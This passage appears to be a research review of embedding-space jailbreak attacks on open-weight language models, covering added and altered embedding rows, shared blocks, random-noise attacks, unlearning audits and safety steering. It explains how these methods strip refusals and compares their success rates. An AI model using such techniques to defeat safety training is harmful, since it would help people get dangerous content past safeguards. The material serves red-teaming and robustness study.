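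An attacker computes a shared block once and can give it to anyone who runs the same model, but a block fitted to each request requires a new search every time. Changing the prompt's own rows also requires a search per request, but gives the attacker more numbers to adjust. If each row has 4,096 numbers, a 20-token prompt has 81,920, compared with 4,096 for one added row. If the changes are small enough, the prompt still decodes to its original text.

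### Embeddings added to the prompt

Schwinn and colleagues conducted the founding study, in which they placed their learned rows after the request. Their preprint and later conference paper report different experiments. For the preprint, they used 520 harmful requests and counted successes by keywords. Attacks fitted to individual requests succeeded every time on nearly every model and setting. The lowest success rate was 99.4 percent, for a single added row on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

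The conference paper uses HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with its own judge model. The attack success rate was 100 percent on all five models in the main comparison: Vicuna, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, and versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks. Schwinn and colleagues allowed ten times as many optimisation steps for the last two.

All of these rates are cumulative. The researchers collected a response at 20 points during each search and counted the request as answered if any of the 20 was harmful. In the preprint, the rate for Llama 2 was 68.5 percent when only the first response with the target opening counted, and 100 percent when any response could count. A cumulative rate near 100 percent can come from a much less reliable attack. If each of 20 independent responses had only a 20 percent chance of being harmful, at least one would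 be harmful 98.8 percent of the time, though responses from one search are not independent. The cumulative rate is a sensible measure of what a patient attacker can obtain, since someone running the model at home can read every response and keep the best, but it is a poor measure of how often one attacked prompt works.

The attack also took only 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, while each of the four text-based attacks tested took at least 213 seconds. One of these, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses gradients to choose tokens to append to the request. GCG and two others got no harmful answers from the hardened Llama 3. The fourth needs a handwritten template for each model, and none existed for the hardened models.

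Attacked models also wrote more predictable text than they did without the attack, so their answers were not random strings. But repetitive text is also predictable, so this finding alone doesn't show that the answers were useful.

### One block for many requests

Schwinn and colleagues fitted a shared block to half of the HarmBench requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6 percent of the unseen requests with Llama 2, 97.5 percent with the hardened Mistral and 96.25 percent with the hardened Llama 3. The block could not have contained answers to requests it was never fitted to, so it must have changed something that many refusals have in common, leaving the model to supply the content. This fits the evidence that a few internal directions control refusal, although Schwinn and colleagues did not examine the activations to check.

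In the preprint, lengthening the shared block lowered its success rate on Vicuna from 87.1 to 71.2 percent. Blocks from the last step of a search also did worse than blocks from earlier steps. Schwinn and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, where the search gets better at producing the target opening but worse at producing a real answer after it.

They compared the shared block with fine-tuning, the usual way to strip refusals from a model whose weights are available. Both versions of the study report a success rate of 88.8 percent for Llama 2 after 50 steps of fine-tuning. In the preprint, they fitted the block to 130 requests and tested it on the remaining 390. It matched the fine-tuning rate after 30 steps and reached 93.6 percent after 90. In the conference paper, it matched the rate after 9 steps and reached 91.6 percent after 20. Neither version explains why the fine-tuning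 figure is identical in both, which is odd because the requests and the scoring changed.

A lead of 2.8 points is about three requests in a hundred, and the study gives no confidence interval for it. The comparison does support the claim that one small block removed Llama 2's refusals about as well as this fine-tuning did, with fewer resources, including less memory. Both versions give the memory figure as 25 percent, which could mean a quarter of the memory or a quarter less.

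The comparison covers one fine-tuning method on one model, and a better method might have outperformed the embedding-space attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, some aimed at the weights and some at internal representations, and tuned each attack to each model. The most severe was typically jailbreak-tuning, a form of fine-tuning. Someone who has the weights can use either fine-tuning or an embedding-space attack, so the latter adds an option that takes little compute, though fine-tuning may do more damage.

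An embedding-space attack can also produce text that works as an attack by itself. Schwinn and colleagues attached a shared block to Llama 2 and asked the model to write text-based attacks, 200 for each unseen request. These had a success rate of 43.6 percent. Without the block, the model generally declined to write them and the rate was 0. The experiment shows that access to one model's embeddings can yield attacks that can be typed into a text box, but not how well they work on commercial products. Replacing each learned row with its nearest token does not produce a working text attack, because the resulting string loses its effect.

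The models in this study are old, and most have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The one larger model is Llama 3 70B, on which the attack fitted to single requests also succeeded 100 percent of the time. The conference paper reports that result in one sentence and does not compare it with other attacks.

### Changing the prompt's own embeddings

Schwinn and colleagues did not modify the request's own embeddings because they expected changes there to overfit and make the text worse. Other attacks do modify them. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) aims to change the features of a prompt's embeddings that trigger refusal while preserving what the prompt asks for. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025) shifts only the embeddings of words that another language model has marked as dangerous, each along a single dimension.

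The most detailed measurements of this design come from Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*. They overlook the two papers from 2025 when they say that earlier work avoided changing the original prompt's embeddings. Their attack changes every row of the prompt's embeddings and adds no rows, with a penalty for moving away from the original. They tested it on four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, using the 520 requests of AdvBench, an older benchmark, and 320 from HarmBench. They counted a response as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 classified it as harmful.

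For comparison, Li and colleagues ran the added-embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues and two text-based attacks, BEAST and a version of GCG. Both text-based attacks append tokens, but BEAST searches for them without gradients. The table gives judge rates in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the two embedding-space attacks.

| Model | Benchmark | Prompt's own rows changed | Rows added | GCG | BEAST |
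|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | AdvBench | 78.7 (75.0–82.1) | 46.2 (41.9–50.4) | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 71.7 (67.9–75.6) | 49.2 (44.8–53.7) | 37.5 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | AdvBench | 72.7 (68.8–76.5) | 18.3 (15.0–21.5) | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AdvBench | 75.6 (71.7–79.2) | 18.1 (14.8–21.5) | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | HarmBench | 49.7 (44.4–55.3) | 33.4 (28.4–38.8) | 21.9 | 43.8 |
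| Llama 2 7B | HarmBench | 45.6 (40.3–51.3) | 39.4 (34.1–44.7) | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | HarmBench | 37.5 (32.2–42.8) | 24.1 (19.4–28.8) | 6.9 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 50.0 (44.4–55.3) | 16.9 (12.8–20.9) | 19.4 | 16.9 |

Changing the prompt's own embedding rows gave the highest rate in all eight rows of the table. The order stays the same if either judge decides alone, or if a success counts when at least one judge finds it. In 22 of the 24 comparisons with another attack, the confidence intervals don't overlap. The two exceptions are on HarmBench, against BEAST on Vicuna and against added rows on Llama 2. The intervals come from resampling the requests, so they show how much the rates might change with other requests of the same kind, but not with another implementation of the same attack.

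In every case the altered prompt decoded to its original text. Saglam and Kalogerias got the same result when steering models towards safety, but here the changes defeat refusals. Li and colleagues describe the unchanged text as a property of the method, but the penalty only discourages large changes, so the claim depends on the decoding results. They also decoded by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a row, so their regions differ a little from the nearest-token regions defined earlier.

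Changing the rows did not usually destroy the meaning of the request. The two judges agreed that 63.6 percent of the 3,360 responses were harmful and disagreed on another 13.9 percent. Another 3.4 percent were recognisable refusals. The remaining 19.0 percent were harmless but contained no refusal phrase. Some of these had drifted off the subject, for example into fiction. The worry about worse text was therefore partly right, since it may apply to up to a fifth of the responses.

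The similar rates across models conceal different patterns of success. On HarmBench the average rate was 45.7 percent. If each model's successes were independent of the others', all four would fail on about

(1 − 0.457)⁴ ≈ 8.7 percent

of the requests. They actually failed together on 36.2 percent, so many HarmBench requests resisted the attack on every model. On AdvBench they failed together on 4.6 percent. That is still more than the 0.4 percent expected by chance, but most of the failures there were particular to one model or a few. Li and colleagues suggest that HarmBench contains a larger core of uniformly resistant requests. The figures can't show whether those requests meet stronger refusals or ask for things that models of this size can't do.

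### Why changing the prompt's own rows did better

Li and colleagues think their attack may do better than attacks that add rows because it has more adjustable values. That is probably not the full explanation, since one row can already make a model output hundreds of chosen random tokens, and Schwinn and colleagues found that extra rows helped little on most models and sometimes did harm. Another possibility is that altering the prompt's own rows avoids the limit on what added rows can do in the first attention step. Li and colleagues also altered the marker tokens that surround the request, including those just before the answer. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction at tokens of this kind, so these rows may matter more than the words of the request. No experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

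A simpler explanation is that Li and colleagues gave their attack more chances. If the first run failed the keyword test, they tried again with a different target, up to four runs in total, while each rival attack had one. They report the effect of the extra runs only in keyword rates. On AdvBench, the first run reached 47.7 percent on Vicuna, 21.7 on Llama 2, 19.2 on Qwen3 and 62.1 on Llama 3.2, while added rows reached 69.8, 40.6, 18.9 and 82.7. With one run each, added rows were ahead on three of the four models, and the same was true on HarmBench.

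Scoring with judges might have reversed that order. On Llama 3.2, added rows had a keyword rate of 82.7 percent on AdvBench but a judge rate of only 18.1 percent, so most of their apparent successes were not harmful answers. Without judge rates for the first run, it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the design and how much from the extra attempts.

The main comparison also lacks rates for the unattacked models. This hardly matters for Llama 2, since Qi and colleagues got no harmful outputs from it without an attack, but it could matter for a model with weaker refusals. Li and colleagues tested no defences and no models above 7 billion parameters.

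### Random changes to the prompt

In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (October 2026), Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues attack models without using a loss. They add random noise to the prompt's own embedding rows and let the model answer. If it refuses, they draw new noise and try again. They tested six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, a third benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses, and the researchers read every one it marked unsafe.

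Every model answered every request at least once. The table compares this with 20 attempts per request on the unattacked models and with the added-embedding attack.

| Model | Requests answered without attack (%) | With rows added (%) | With repeated random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13 | 95 | 100 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16 | 75 | 100 |
| GLM-4 9B | 56 | 88 | 100 |
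| SmolLM3 3B | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 70 | 100 |

The last two models answered almost everything without an attack, so their results can't show whether noise overcomes refusals. Noise had the most striking effect on Llama 3.1, which refused 92 of the 100 requests in all 20 ordinary attempts. With noise, it took 1.8 attempts on average to get an unsafe answer, and never more than 16. Qwen2.5 required more attempts. With noise, it answered 93 of the 100 requests within 20 attempts, and the last of the other seven took 160.

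As noted earlier, random noise is a poor way to find the weak direction in a refusal, but it can still work if it is much longer than a perturbation aimed in that direction. For the four models that refused a substantial share of requests, the noise ranged from about 40 percent of the length of the prompt's embeddings to more than twice that length.

Dubey and colleagues find it remarkable that the models still understood the requests. The geometry of high dimensions offers a partial explanation. If noise of length 2 is added to a token's embedding of length 1 with 4,096 numbers, the part of the noise that points in any given direction is typically about 2/64, or 0.03. Even the largest part pointing towards any of 100,000 other tokens would be only about 0.14. If those tokens are unrelated and also have length 1, they lie about 1.41 away, and the embedding decodes to a different token only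 if the noise moves it more than 0.71 towards one of them. So an embedding can move twice its own length and still be closest to its original token. This calculation assumes an idealised vocabulary, since Dubey and colleagues don't report what their altered prompts decode to. It suggests that a word can remain recognisable even when the noise is longer than its embedding, but it doesn't explain why refusals break down before comprehension does.

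The 100 percent figure needs some care because it is cumulative, like Schwinn and colleagues' rates, and because a response counted as unsafe if it supplied even part of what was requested. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which only random noise succeeded, and seven of them are requests for personalised medical or financial advice, where safe and unsafe answers are hard to tell apart. They also name two requests about harassment and mass violence that no other attack could get answered. Longer noise produced more gibberish and more answers in the wrong language, so an attacker has to sort through the output.

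The attack is still worrying because the attacker needs no gradients and no target, only the ability to add numbers to the model's input embeddings.

### Disagreement between the studies

The three main studies all ran the added-embedding attack but reported very different success rates. On Llama 2 with HarmBench requests, Schwinn and colleagues reported 100 percent and Li and colleagues 39.4 percent. On Mistral 7B, Schwinn and colleagues reported 100 percent and Dubey and colleagues 70 percent. Dubey and colleagues' model answered 99 percent of harmful requests without the attack, so the attack was probably poorly tuned or ruining the answers. Reported speeds also differed. Schwinn and colleagues' attack took little more than a second on average, while Dubey and colleagues found the same method slower than their own, which typically took up to a minute.

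Some of the gap comes from how successes were counted. Schwinn and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 20 responses generated during the search succeeded, while Li and colleagues judged only the final response. The requests, judges and model versions also differed. Researchers tend to tune their own attack more carefully than the ones they compare it with, and in each of these studies, the researchers' own attack did best. There is strong evidence that all three designs can overcome refusals in small open models, because separate groups found this with different methods, but only weak evidence about which design works best.

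### Larger models and reasoning models

These studies include only one result for a model with more than 9 billion parameters, Llama 3 70B. Larger models have longer embeddings, and nothing in the capacity measurements suggests that these would give an attacker less control. But larger models may have had more thorough refusal training, and one experiment on a model from 2024 can't show how well current models would resist the attack.

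There appears to be no published test of whether embedding-space attacks can overcome the refusals of a reasoning model that reliably refuses without them. SmolLM3's developers describe it as a reasoning model, but it answered 97 percent of the harmful requests even without an attack. The nearest result is from *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), whose attack has a different goal. It places a learned embedding before a problem to keep the model reasoning without end. This embedding made a Llama-based reasoning model run to its maximum output length in 100 percent of cases.

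This shows that an added embedding can influence a chain of thought long after the chain begins. Keeping a model in a loop is probably easier than leading it to a harmful answer, because a loop can repeat one pattern, while a model that reasons before answering has many chances to reconsider the request. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the chain of thought largely determines whether a reasoning model refuses, so an attack would have to affect the conclusion of the chain as well as the first words of the reply.

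## What a successful attack shows about the model

An attack with a success rate near 100 percent may not give the attacker everything the model was trained to withhold. That depends on what the researchers counted as a success and on whether the content came from the model or from the attack.

### Responses that keywords misread

In the AdvBench tests by Li and colleagues, keyword counts greatly overstated the success of added embeddings against Llama 3.2. But they understated the success of the team's own attack on Qwen3, whose success rate was 38.7 percent by keywords and 72.7 percent by judges. At least 177 responses that both judges found harmful must therefore have contained a phrase from the refusal list.

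Li and colleagues read the cases where the two measures disagreed. Some of the false successes repeated one token hundreds of times. Others introduced dangerous instructions but then listed baking ingredients, or answered a request for computer code with a screenplay. A few were real refusals in Chinese, which a list of English phrases can't detect. The missed successes were mostly harmful answers with a warning attached, because the list also includes words such as "illegal".

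The table gives both error rates for each attack, over four models and two benchmarks.

| Attack | No refusal phrase, but harmless to both judges (%) | Refusal phrase, but harmful to both judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt's own rows changed | 19.0 | 21.8 |
| Rows added | 32.7 | 14.6 |
| GCG | 32.0 | 8.0 |
| BEAST | 24.3 | 4.9 |

For the attack that changes the prompt's own rows, the keyword test misclassified about 41 percent of the responses, but the two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total. A keyword rate can therefore be close to a judge rate even when the two measures differ on which requests the model answered.

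Judges make mistakes too. The two that Li and colleagues used agreed on 88.0 percent of responses, but both could be wrong about the same response, and the study had no human labels to check them against. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on responses from models under attack. Accuracy depended heavily on which model was attacked, and many judges did little better than random guessing. The paper's explanation is that attacks can distort a model's text and that a judge validated on one model's output may do worse on another's. Dubey and colleagues read every response that their judge marked unsafe, which can catch false alarms but not harmful responses that the judge missed.

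A judge that reliably identifies harmful answers may still miss factual errors. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, or whether pushing a model towards a cooperative opening makes it invent more. Li and colleagues had their judges assess harm and didn't check accuracy either. An answer can be fluent, detailed and wrong, especially when it comes from a model with 3 billion parameters. The success rates in both studies show that the models stopped refusing, but not how much dangerous knowledge they had.

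### Facts that a model was trained to lose

Correctness is easier to check when a question has one known answer, as in research on unlearning. Unlearning means training a model to lose chosen facts, such as a person's address, while keeping its other abilities. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never been trained on those facts. Retraining a large model without them is too expensive, so researchers usually fine-tune the existing one, either by raising its loss on the facts or by training it to respond "I don't know". The fine-tuned model may still contain a fact that it no longer gives when asked. Schwinn and colleagues proposed using embedding-space attacks to check for such facts.

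One preprint tested the attack on a public version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The original Llama 2 answered 19 of 55 short-answer questions (34.5 percent), and the unlearned version answered 2 (3.6 percent). Under attack, the unlearned version answered up to 17 (30.9 percent). The attack was optimized only to make the model begin its reply agreeably, and a check found that none of the target openings gave away the answer.

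The comparison that suggests an almost complete recovery is uneven. The original model had one attempt at each question, while the attack got credit if the answer appeared in any response during the search, including text decoded from the model's intermediate layers. When only ordinary output counted, the attack's best score was 25.5 percent.

Asking the unlearned model the same question repeatedly worked nearly as well as attacking it. Schwinn and colleagues asked each question 100 times without an attack, with the randomness of the model's answers turned up, and got the right answer at least once for 27.8 percent of the questions. The attack's main advantage was efficiency, since 9.7 percent of its responses were correct once the search had produced the agreeable opening, compared with 3.6 percent of the responses sampled without it.

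The sampling result also suggests that the model had kept some facts and not others. If every question had a 3.6 percent chance of a correct answer on each attempt, then 100 attempts would have answered

1 − 0.964¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97 percent

of them. The actual figure was 27.8 percent, so the correct answers must have been concentrated on a minority of the questions.

The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. These authors can't have appeared in Llama 2's pretraining data, so Schwinn and colleagues first trained the model on the whole benchmark and then made it unlearn 1 percent. They scored its answers with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers. Attacks raised the score from 0.28 or 0.26, depending on the unlearning method, to between 0.49 and 0.54.

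This evidence is weaker than the Harry Potter result because word overlap is a crude measure of knowledge. If the right answer is "Her father was a baker", then "Her father was a pilot" shares four of the five words and scores 0.8. Some of the rise may come from answers that have the right form but the wrong content. To find out how much, someone would have to run the same attack on a Llama 2 model that had never been trained on TOFU.

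### Attacks that supply the answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did include such a model. They reasoned that a model that has really lost a fact should need more learned embeddings to produce it. For each TOFU question, they added embeddings and trained them until the model gave the reference answer, using more when the search failed. The table gives the average number of embeddings needed.

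| State of the model | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the facts | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the facts | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (range over seven methods) | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though that alone doesn't prove they are zero, since the number of rows varied a lot between questions. But when Chen and colleagues let the search run longer, one or two rows were enough for every answer in every model. The number of rows didn't even distinguish a model that had just learned the facts from one that had never seen them, so it can't be used to tell whether unlearning worked.

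They then replaced the answers with random strings, which no model could have learned. One row produced 150 random characters, and ten rows produced over 400. Each character came from a set of 94 and so takes about 6.6 bits. The 150-character string therefore takes roughly 980 bits, well within the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues measured for a single embedding in a model of similar size. An ordinary sentence takes far fewer bits than a random string of the same length, so one row can easily hold a short fact.

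The critique by Chen and colleagues rules out auditing unlearning with embedding-space attacks that train towards the right answer, but not with attacks that withhold it. Their conclusion that embedding-space attacks are too powerful for such audits, which *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, repeats, is therefore too broad. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the right answer was the target of the search, so the gradient could write it into the learned rows. The searches of Schwinn and colleagues had no access to the answer, so when their attacked model correctly named Harry Potter's godfather, the name must have come from the model, unless it was a lucky guess. Schwinn and colleagues appear not to have published a reply.

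Part of the critique does affect the Harry Potter test. Chen and colleagues found that the same unlearned model produced all the supposedly forgotten information when they reworded the prompts by hand and used a chat format. The score of 3.6 percent without an attack may therefore be due more to the wording and format of the prompts than to forgetting.

Some attacks do give evidence of what a model retains. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimated from models' internal representations how much of the unlearned material remained. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters, this estimate correlated strongly with the success of two attacks. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested eight unlearning methods with simple changes of wording. Two methods held up well. With a third, irrelevant filler text in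 another language brought accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge back to 57.3 percent, although the filler can't have contained the answers. Because the results differed between methods, they are more informative than those of an attack that succeeds on every model.

### Testing on questions the search has not seen

Even when the target leaves out the answer, the learned rows may pick up something specific to each question. An auditor can avoid this by training one soft prompt on some questions and testing it on others. Schwinn and colleagues trained on a quarter of the Harry Potter questions, and the best version of the attack answered 12 of the remaining 42, or 28.6 percent. Other versions did much worse, and with so few questions, the best of several results probably overstates the attack's success rate a little. Still, the soft prompt could not have stored the answers to those 42 questions,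 because it was not trained on them.

The same reasoning applies to the shared blocks that worked on harmful requests they were not fitted to. The critique of soft-token audits therefore barely weakens the finding that these attacks defeat refusals.

Auditors who fine-tune the model can similarly use unrelated training material. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model trained to forget hazardous biology. After unlearning, the model scored 29.9 percent on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25. After further training on just five examples from outside the forgotten material, it scored 62.4 percent, close to the 64.4 percent it scored before unlearning. The test has over a thousand questions, so five examples can hardly have taught the model the answers.

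But a model can improve on unseen questions without having known the answers. Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions it hadn't been trained on. Facts about one invented author shouldn't reveal anything about another, so TOFU must contain patterns that make its answers easier to guess. An auditor who tests a model on held-out questions could mistake this guessing for recovered knowledge.

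### Comparing with a model that never learned the facts

Guessing of this kind should help a model that never learned the facts just as much, so an audit needs such a model as a control. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, gave each a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number, and trained two models on this information. They then applied five unlearning methods to a few of the facts. As a control, they trained another model on everything except those facts.

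Their audit used no learned prompt. It gave the model the question and the start of the answer, and allowed only characters that could come next in the answer's format, such as a postcode. Where unlearning had worked by raising the loss on the right answer, they picked the *least* likely character at each step. A model that never learned a digit gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of around 0.1. If unlearning has pushed the right digit down to 0.0001, picking the least likely digit recovers it.

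One unlearned model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, and the usual measure indicated complete forgetting. The audit recovered 97 percent of the postcodes, scored by matching characters. On the control model, the same audit recovered postcodes no better than the model's ordinary answers did. The test covered only five people, but a six-character postcode is very hard to guess, so the contrast is convincing.

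The result for a model trained to say it doesn't know is closer to the case of refusal. When Hu and colleagues limited this model to possible answers and took the most likely one, the error rate for blood types fell from 85 to 10 percent. The model still contained the information it had learned not to give. Another method, negative preference optimization, resisted this simple audit much better, but a wider search through likely postcodes still came closer to the truth than the same number of random guesses.

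*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compares unlearned models with a control that never learned the facts, and includes new wordings of the questions. Many unlearned models matched the control on the phrasings used in unlearning. On new paraphrases, they assigned the supposedly forgotten facts higher probability than the control did, by an average of 2.82 nats, or a factor of about 17. Comparison with a control can therefore falsely reassure an auditor who tests only the phrasings used in unlearning.

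### Limiting what the prompt can carry

An auditor can also limit how much information the attack is able to supply. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits state an "injection budget", and they give a rough calculation for a text-based attack on the biology test. The attack adds 100 optimised tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Specifying the right option out of four takes 2 bits, so specifying the answers to 55 percent of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. In principle, the added text could have contained every answer the model got right.

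The calculation shows only that this was possible. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers contain less than 20 bits of information, and had no obvious source for the rest. Feng and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that included a source. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B until it had memorised the test, optimised a prefix on that copy using seven questions, and gave the prefix to the ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They read this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prefix might also have helped the model use what it already knew or handle the multiple-choice format. Testing a prefix optimised on the ordinary model would help separate these explanations.

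The answer format affects the score. In another test, an unlearned model under a text-based attack scored 53.9 percent when it chose a lettered option, but only 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer out. An audit that used only multiple-choice questions would have overstated how much the model could tell a user.

Limiting a soft prompt by its number of rows is too coarse. One row in Llama 3.1 8B can supply about 4,500 bits. That is 3.5 bits for each of 1,300 multiple-choice questions, more than the 2 needed to specify each answer. An auditor could instead let the search adjust only some of the numbers in a row. If control falls in proportion to how many numbers can change, as Fort found in smaller models, a limit of 20 bits would allow changes to about 18 of the 4,096 numbers. That would be too little to make the model output a chosen postcode, which takes about 24 bits, but might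 be enough to make it likely to open its reply agreeably. Nobody appears to have run an audit with so tight a limit.

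## Steering a model toward safe output through its embeddings

Someone who can change a prompt's embeddings can also make a model's replies less harmful. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) did this with pretrained models, which tend to continue abusive text with more abuse. Their *Test-Time Safety Alignment* applies nearly the same method to aligned models given harmful and adversarial prompts. The method requires no training and doesn't aim for any particular reply. It needs only a model whose embeddings can be changed and a harm scorer, an external classifier that rates how harmful text is.

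### From a harm score to a step

Let f(X) be the reply that a model writes from the prompt embeddings X, and let h be the scorer, which gives each reply a number from 0 to 1. The method tries to lower

Φ(X) = h(f(X))

Ordinary gradient descent cannot be used because the scorers in both studies are online services that return a score but no gradient. Replies also consist of whole tokens, so a tiny change to X usually leaves the reply unchanged, and a slightly larger one may change it substantially. The score therefore moves in jumps, and its slope at a single point can be useless.

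The solution is to consider the average score over a cloud of random changes to X:

Φ_μ(X) = E[Φ(X + μU)]

Here U is a random matrix of the same shape as X, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution, and μ sets how widely the samples spread around X. This average changes smoothly even when individual scores jump. The formula for its gradient uses scores but no derivatives of them, so a program can estimate the gradient by running the model a few times.

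For aligned models, the search goes as follows:

1. The model writes a reply from the current X, and the scorer rates it.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the program draws N random matrices U₁ to U_N, runs the model on each X + μUᵢ and has the replies scored. These trial runs are called probes.
4. The differences in score give an estimate of the gradient: g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ
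5. The program moves X by a fixed length η in the opposite direction: X ← X − η g/‖g‖
6. If X now points too far away from the original embeddings, the program pulls it back to a set limit. Then the next round begins.

The search runs for at most ten rounds and keeps the best X it has found.

Suppose the current reply scores 0.60, μ is 0.1, and the reply to the first probe scores 0.52. The slope along U₁ is (0.52 − 0.60)/0.1 = −0.8, so the method moves X towards U₁. If a second probe scores 0.63, the slope along U₂ is 0.3. The estimate is then

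g = ½ (−0.8 U₁ + 0.3 U₂) = −0.4 U₁ + 0.15 U₂

and the step goes towards U₁ and, less strongly, away from U₂. A probe that leaves the score unchanged has no influence. Dividing by ‖g‖ makes every step equally long, so the size of the differences affects only the mix of directions.

The limit in the last step is loose, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 between the new and the original embeddings. A change at right angles to the original matrix could be almost five times as long as the matrix before reaching that limit. The embeddings stay close to their starting point mostly because the steps are short and few.

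### Less toxic text from pretrained models

The first study used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments that tend to draw abusive continuations. Each model generated three 20-token continuations per prompt, with little randomness, and Google's Perspective service scored them for toxicity. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5.

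Saglam and Kalogerias also used a larger model from the same family to measure perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

| Model | Toxic rate before | Toxic rate after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
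| GPT-2 Large | 0.639 | 0.003 | 4.13 | 5.53 | 3.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.588 | 0.002 | 3.36 | 4.57 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.295 | 0.003 | 4.28 | 4.20 | 1.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.617 | 0.060 | 3.54 | 5.21 | 3.15 |

The toxic rates overstate the method's success because the search stopped once the toxicity score fell below 0.5, the same threshold that defines the toxic rate. Each prompt's highest score, averaged across prompts, is more informative. For GPT-2 Large, this average fell from 0.591 to 0.156, far below the stopping threshold.

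RAD, a rival method, does not change the embeddings and instead uses a trained reward model to adjust next-token probabilities. At nearly the same perplexity (5.50), RAD reduced GPT-2 Large's average to 0.209. Saglam and Kalogerias then rescored the same continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that had not been used in the search. The averages were 0.114 for their method and 0.121 for RAD. The text was still less toxic by this measure, but most of the lead over RAD disappeared. The lead was also tiny on Llama 3.1, at 0.123 against 0.127, and larger on the other two models.

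The method was slower than RAD. It took 4.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 Large and 9.0 on Llama 3.1, while RAD took 0.6 and 1.0. A few difficult prompts account for much of this time, since the median for Llama 3.1 was 3.3 seconds.

More random sampling makes the search harder, because two replies to the same X can have very different scores. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore averaged eight continuations for every score, so a round with eight probes required 72 continuations. Across 25 samples per prompt, GPT-2 Large's toxic rate fell from 0.991 to zero. Its perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98, higher than with any of the rival settings in that comparison. Qwen3's perplexity rose only from 7.59 to 7.87.

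### Fewer flagged replies from aligned models

Such a search is harder with an aligned model, which mostly refuses or complies, so there may be no gradual path from a harmful reply to a harmless one. Harm must also be judged by meaning here, since polite instructions for a crime contain no abusive words. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore switched to OpenAI's moderation service, which rates a text in 13 categories such as violence, self-harm and illicit activity. They used the highest score and stopped the search when it fell below 0.1.

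They tested five models on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a benchmark that hides requests inside role play and other misleading framings, and on 400 direct requests from HarmBench. The table shows how many prompts led to replies that the moderation service flagged as harmful.

| Model | WildJailbreak before | WildJailbreak after | HarmBench before | HarmBench after | Seconds per WildJailbreak prompt |
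|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 | 21.1 |

Only Gemma 3 still gave flagged replies. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that its embeddings are too short to allow a safe direction, or that its safety training is too limited for any nearby embedding to produce a harmless reply.

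Most prompts needed no search, because the first reply already scored below 0.1. For Llama 3.1, the search ran on 218 of the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. If the 12.2 seconds is an average over those 218, the average over the whole set is about 1.3 seconds per prompt. By Saglam and Kalogerias's own figures, everything other than the moderation service took 10.5 of the 12.2 seconds, although they call the service's response time the main bottleneck.

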